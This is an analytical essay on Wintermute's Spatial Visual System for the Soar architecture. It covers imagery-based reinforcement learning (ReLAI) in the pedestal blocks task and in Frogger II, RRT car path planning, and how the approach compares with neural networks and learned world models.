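Laird's 2022 introduction still describes SVS as the layer between working memory and perception. In one example, a robot arm moves in front of the camera and hides a block. SVS keeps a three-dimensional representation of the arm and the objects, so the agent can work out that the block is behind the arm and keep its symbol in working memory.

The downloadable version, however, is rather different from Wintermute's. In March 2013, somebody asked the Soar mailing list about its computer vision work. The reply, in *Status of computer vision in SOAR?* (2013), was that SVS might be in the next release and that Joseph Xu had written it. Xu, who worked on the 2010 and 2012 papers, completed a doctoral thesis on learning motion models that year.

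The current Soar manual's chapter, *Spatial Visual System*, describes a scene made of points, lines, spheres and convex polyhedrons. Every Soar state has its own copy of the scene, so an agent can try a move in a substate without changing the original. Rules can combine queries, for example to find the smallest object touching a table, and can have SVS update the results as the scene changes. But the chapter does not describe predicate projection, perceptual memory or motion models. It also describes rules that access numbers directly, by reading an object's coordinates or setting new ones.

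Wintermute's SVS handled the geometry of the "between" query, but no command in the manual now creates a line from the description "between A and B". One of the agent's rules could instead read the two positions, calculate the midpoint (5, 0) and the length 10, add a thin box of that length, and test whether it intersects C. If the line from A to B were slanted, the rule would also need trigonometry to rotate the box. Alternatively, a programmer could write a new query in C++ and recompile Soar.

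SVS is still part of Soar, and the page for its command, *svs*, explains how to turn the system on and off and view the scene. It's harder to tell how much researchers use it. Soar's bibliography, *Publications*, lists four papers for 2026, none with a title about spatial reasoning or imagery. For 2025 it lists an article and a dissertation by James Boggs on combining visual and symbolic reasoning, which suggests that research on the visual side was still active.

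The pixel-based part now seems to be used mainly in research. The manual describes no memory for pixels. Laird's 2022 introduction includes two-dimensional images in SVS, for video games, but calls the long-term memory for images "still experimental". It also describes an agent by Boggs that imagines the word WOW, turns it upside down and recognises it as MOM.

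## Why might symbols alone fall short, and what do Wintermute's agents show?

Wintermute starts by assuming that an agent picks one action at a time, using symbols that are either the same or different, with no degrees of similarity. Soar works this way. If two situations have the same symbolic description, the agent will do the same thing in both, so the description has to change whenever the right action changes. Otherwise it should change as little as possible, because the agent has to learn what to do under each new description.

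In the ordinary blocks world, statements like on(A, B) meet both requirements, and one plan covers blocks of every size and colour. Wintermute identifies two problems in less convenient tasks. The first, perceptual abstraction, is turning a detailed scene into symbols good enough for choosing actions. The second, irreducibility, arises when a task has no compact symbolic description, for instance because the right action depends continuously on exact details.

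### When the symbols leave out what matters

Wintermute illustrates perceptual abstraction with the "pedestal blocks world". An agent must place three blocks on a row of five pedestals, in the order A, B, C from left to right. It moves A first, then B, then C, and each block must stand at the centre of its pedestal. A correct arrangement earns 100 points, minus 10 for each empty pedestal to the left of C, so blocks on pedestals 1, 3 and 4 earn 90. An incorrect arrangement loses 10 points. If a block doesn't fit where the agent puts it, the agent loses 100 points and the attempt ends.

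Suppose A is on pedestal 1, and pedestal 2 is the same height, with its centre 3 units to the right. If A is 4 units wide and B is 3, A reaches 2 units towards pedestal 2 and B would reach 1.5 units back, so they would collide. If A is only 2 units wide, B fits with half a unit to spare. The symbols on(A, pedestal1), on(B, table) and on(C, table) are the same in both cases, so an agent with only these symbols can't determine when to use pedestal 2.

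If a programmer added the missing fact as a symbol, say collision_if_moved(B, pedestal2), perception would have to work it out from the sizes and positions of several objects, and the next task would need some other fact. Forbus, Nielsen and Faltings (1991), in *Qualitative spatial reasoning*, suspected that no fixed vocabulary would be enough. Their "poverty conjecture" is that no purely qualitative representation of space, meaning one without measurements, is general-purpose.

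One of their examples is a pair of wheels, one with a bump and the other with a notch. Whether they roll smoothly against each other depends on the exact shapes of the bump and notch and on the sizes of the wheels. Suppose the bump fits the notch perfectly, but the first wheel is 10 units around and the second is 12. If the bump and notch start aligned, then after one turn of the first wheel the bump comes down 2 units away from the notch. You can't work this out from the words "bump", "notch" and "fits" alone.

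Forbus and colleagues did not prove the conjecture. They point out that researchers had tried for years to find such a representation and failed, though they concede that someone still might. They also cite evidence that people usually need a diagram or a model unless a spatial problem is very easy. The wheel example is more persuasive than either point, because it is easy to keep inventing cases in which one more measurement changes the answer. Their remedy was to keep a diagram with measurements and compute from it whatever symbols the task required. They used this method in CLOCK, a program that used the shapes of a mechanical clock's parts to work out how the clock behaves.

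SVS takes a similar approach but adds imagined actions. In the pedestal task, the agent imagines B on pedestal 2 and queries whether it intersects anything. Intersection is a general relation from the fixed library, but here the answer supplies the fact that this task needs. In *Integrating Action and Reasoning through Simulation* (2009), Wintermute suggested that the conjecture might not even apply to SVS, because its symbols only have to describe the scene after the agent has imagined an action and don't have to predict the action's effects.

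An agent that has only the "on" statements can't work out how wide A is, however much it computes, so the problem goes beyond efficiency. Anderson's argument that pictures and propositions can be equivalent doesn't help, because it assumes that converting one to the other loses nothing. The agent could instead store every coordinate as a symbol, but then almost every scene would count as new, and it would have nothing to learn from.

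The argument is strong against using abstract descriptions alone but weaker against symbol-processing in general, because rules that did arithmetic on stored coordinates would in effect be using a quantitative scene. Wintermute also notes that the argument supports detailed representations of any kind, not just pictures.

### Learning from an imagined result

To test the idea, Wintermute combined imagery with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of the long-run reward it expects from each action in each situation. The simplest way to use imagery is to add the predicted collisions to the description of the current situation. If A is on pedestal 1 and the agent is about to move B, each of the four free pedestals may or may not cause a collision, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. With four moves to evaluate under each pattern, the table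 needs up to 64 entries. Most of these distinctions are unnecessary, since a collision on pedestal 5 has little bearing on the value of putting B on pedestal 2.

Wintermute's alternative, introduced in *Using Imagery to Simplify Perceptual Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2010), is ReLAI, short for Reinforcement Learning with Abstraction and Imagery. It values an action by the symbolic state that the agent predicts will follow:

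1. The agent imagines each possible action in the scene.
2. It queries each imagined scene and describes the result in symbols.
3. It looks up the value stored for that description.
4. It usually takes the action with the highest value, and sometimes a random one in order to explore.
5. It uses what happens next to correct the value stored for the action it took.

ReLAI describes the move of B by where B ends up and whether it collides, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 entries instead of 64. With n free pedestals, the upper limit is 2n entries with ReLAI and n × 2ⁿ without it. For eight free pedestals, these limits are 16 and 2,048.

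The correction in the last step is the usual one for Q-learning:

Q(c) ← Q(c) + α[r + γ max Q(c′) − Q(c)].

Here c is the description predicted for the action taken, r is the reward, and max Q(c′) is the highest value among the results predicted for the next move. α controls how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose α is 0.3 and γ is 0.9, and "A on 1, B on 2, no collision" has a value of 40. The agent makes that move, receives no reward yet, and sees that it can now place C for a value of 100. The new estimate is 40 + 0.3 × (90 − 40) = 55.

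Wintermute compared ReLAI with three other agents. One had the same collision predictions but stored them as part of the current situation, one had only the "on" statements, and one acted at random. Each agent ran for 25 trials of 10,000 episodes, with new block sizes and pedestal positions every time. ReLAI learned much faster than the others. The agent that stored its predictions did better than the one with only "on" statements, and both did better than the random agent. Wintermute gives the scores only as graphs.

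This experiment is better designed than the scout experiment because it separates two possible benefits. The agent that stored its predictions differed from the "on" agent only in the information it had, so its higher score shows that the missing information mattered. ReLAI had no more information than that agent, so its further gain came from linking each prediction to the action that would cause it. The random agent is less informative. Wintermute used it in place of an agent with a table of raw pictures, which would hardly ever see the same picture twice. The experiment did not include a neural network, which can treat similar pictures alike.

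Wintermute also worked out when ReLAI is guaranteed to learn the best policy. Three conditions must hold:

- The agent correctly predicts the next symbolic state for every action, including those it doesn't take.
- The reward depends only on that next symbolic state.
- Once the current symbolic state and the action are known, the previous scene and action give no further information about the next symbolic state.

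Learning directly from symbols typically also requires the symbols to contain all the relevant information in the current scene. ReLAI avoids this requirement because its imagery uses information from the scene itself.

The pedestal task still fails the third condition. Sizes and positions stay fixed throughout an attempt, so the earlier scene contains information about later collisions that the symbols omit. Wintermute therefore considers a variant in which the sizes and positions change at random after every move while the symbols stay the same. This variant meets the condition and has the same best policy, which is to place each block, in order, as far left as it will fit. The agent's experience in the two versions is almost identical, apart from some correlation between the collisions of different blocks. This explains why ReLAI worked in the experiment, but the guarantee still does not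 apply to the original task.

### Frogger II

Wintermute then tried ReLAI on a real arcade game, *Frogger II* for the Atari 2600. The agent had to steer a frog up through nine rows of water without hitting a moving obstacle or leaving the play area, while a current pulled the frog to the right. The agent received 1,000 points for winning, −1,000 for losing, 10 for moving up, −10 for moving down, and −1 for every step.

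Two agents used the same symbols: the frog's row, whether it was on the left, in the middle or on the right, whether it was touching an obstacle, and whether an obstacle or screen edge was within 10 pixels in each of four directions. The ReLAI agent applied these symbols to imagined scenes, which it produced by moving the nearby obstacles forward at their current speeds and then adding the effect of each of its five possible actions. The other agent applied them only to the current scene.

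After 30 trials of 6,000 episodes each, Wintermute tested the final policies on 700 games per agent, without random exploration and with unwinnable games removed. The ReLAI agent won 70% of its games and averaged a reward of 439. The agent without imagery won 45% and averaged −66. Nearly all of the difference in reward comes from the difference in win rates. If every game not won was lost, winning and losing alone would give averages of 400 and −100.

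A smaller table probably doesn't explain this result. The symbols allow at most 9 × 3 × 2 × 2⁴ = 864 descriptions, or 4,320 entries with five actions. ReLAI's table has the same limit, because Wintermute added the proposed action to its descriptions to account for the points for moving up and down. The ReLAI agent had better information because it could predict whether a fish would hit the frog, while the other agent could detect only that a fish was near.

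So a fixed set of queries became more useful when the agent could apply it to a predicted scene. It is less clear that the prediction had to use a scene made of shapes. Extra symbols for each obstacle's speed and direction might have helped the other agent too, but Wintermute didn't test this. The emulator also paused while the agents computed, so the results don't reflect the time that imagery takes. Wintermute reports similar results for two other games, *Space Invaders* and *Fast Eddie*.

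### Planning a path for a car

Wintermute's example of irreducibility is driving a car through a tight space. Three numbers describe where the car is and which way it faces, but the driver can only steer and go forwards or backwards. Because the car can't slide sideways, it may be unable to get into a gap that is wide enough for it.

Programmers often handle precise movement with a self-contained controller. A gripper controller, for example, can handle the motor voltages, so Soar's rules need to represent only that it reliably moves a block from one stack to another. This approach doesn't work well for the car, because it is hard to describe in symbols when a steering controller will reach its goal and when it will hit something. Wintermute's agent instead runs the controller in imagination to see what happens.

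The agent uses an existing robotics algorithm called RRT (rapidly-exploring random trees). It starts with the car's current position and picks a random point, or sometimes the goal. It then selects the nearest position that it knows the car can reach and that has the point in front of it, and simulates driving from there towards the point. If the imagined car hits nothing, its new position becomes another branch of the tree. The agent repeats this until a branch reaches the goal. Soar's rules store the tree as pointers to imagined cars, while SVS keeps the exact positions and simulates the driving.

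In 100 trials on one course, the planner needed an average of 12 of these imagined drives. Wintermute reported in 2009 that it needed 128 with a simpler controller that steered straight for each point and ignored obstacles, so much of the planner's efficiency came from the steering controller. SVS also made it easy to swap controllers with few changes to the rest of the agent.

But Wintermute compared only controllers. He didn't test a rival planning method or connect the planner to a real robot. The simulation also reset the steering to straight ahead at the start of each new branch, which a real car can't do instantly. Wintermute fairly calls the agent an "existence proof" that Soar with SVS can run the algorithm. Engineers had already used RRT on real vehicles, including MIT's entry in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for self-driving cars. Their success supports planning by simulation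 but also shows that such planning doesn't need Soar.

The car example doesn't prove that symbols are impossible, either. Wintermute accepts that a program could build a cautious symbolic map of the clearly passable areas, though its routes would be worse. "Irreducible" is best read as meaning that any adequate symbolic version would be too large to use.

### What the agents did not learn

In *Frogger II*, a program picked out the objects from the game's pixels, but a person had to tune it, supply the object labels and add some code specific to the game. The frog's motion model was also ready-made, including the fact that "up" moves the frog 12 units. Wintermute used reinforcement learning partly to reduce the role of hand-written knowledge, and the agents learned which actions to choose but not how to predict the results.

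The agents also did not learn which queries to make. Wintermute decided that the frog should check for obstacles within 10 pixels and that the block agent should check for collisions. Much of the difficulty of perceptual abstraction lies in knowing which facts a new task requires. Imagery lets an agent obtain many more facts from SVS's fixed library, but somebody still has to choose among them.

### Could a neural network do without the scene?

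The main objection is that both problems depend on the assumption about discrete symbols. A small change in a neural network's input can produce a small change in its output, so what the network learns in one situation can carry over to similar ones. If it can learn good actions directly from raw input, it may not need a library of relations or a separate scene.

Wintermute replies by pointing to TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's successful backgammon program of the 1990s. TD-Gammon looked ahead by working out the board that each possible move would produce. It then calculated some features of that board and used a neural network to estimate its value. This is much like ReLAI with a network in place of the table, so Wintermute concludes that imagery and neural networks are at least partly complementary.

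The example shows that the two can work together, but not that a network needs imagery. Wintermute only presumes that looking ahead was important to TD-Gammon's performance. Backgammon is also an easy case for prediction, because its rules determine exactly what the board will look like after a move, whereas predicting a car's path requires a model of how the car turns.

Later networks have strengthened the objection. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point to agents that handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit model of their environment. But they also prove that an agent can't be competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals without learning to predict what its actions do. This knowledge may be hidden in the agent's policy, the way it chooses actions, but they can recover it by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible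 goals and noting which it pursues. A competent agent will tend to pursue the more achievable goal, so enough of these choices reveal the probabilities of different outcomes.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain state. Suppose the agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

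√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for goals of up to 51 steps and 0.053 for goals of up to 201 steps. More capable agents must therefore have better models. Agents that pursue only immediate results need no model.

This theorem supports Wintermute on prediction, since an agent with long-term goals has to know what its actions do. But it also supports the objectors on the scene, since the agent needn't have labelled shapes or a separate place to imagine them. Richens and colleagues also say their proof doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) sets out to remove.

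Many researchers now train world models explicitly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how an agent can use one to plan before it acts, or to practise in simulation and improve its policy. Planning this way is close to Wintermute's simulative imagery and supports his view that imagining actions is useful. World models also address one of the main weaknesses of SVS, because researchers train them on data such as videos and robot recordings instead of writing functions by hand.

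The same research counts against the kind of scene Wintermute proposed. Some world models predict future images, but others predict only a compact, learned internal code. Zhu says a model should capture what is useful for prediction and decisions and need not reproduce every detail. Wintermute wanted the concrete scene to preserve as many distinctions as possible, so that the agent could later query it in ways nobody had foreseen. A compact code may lack the detail that a new query depends on, which is also a problem with symbolic descriptions such as on(A, B).

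Models that generate images while reasoning are closer to SVS, because they produce a picture they can inspect. They support Wintermute's case only if the picture improves the answer, and testing that requires comparing them with the same model reasoning in words.
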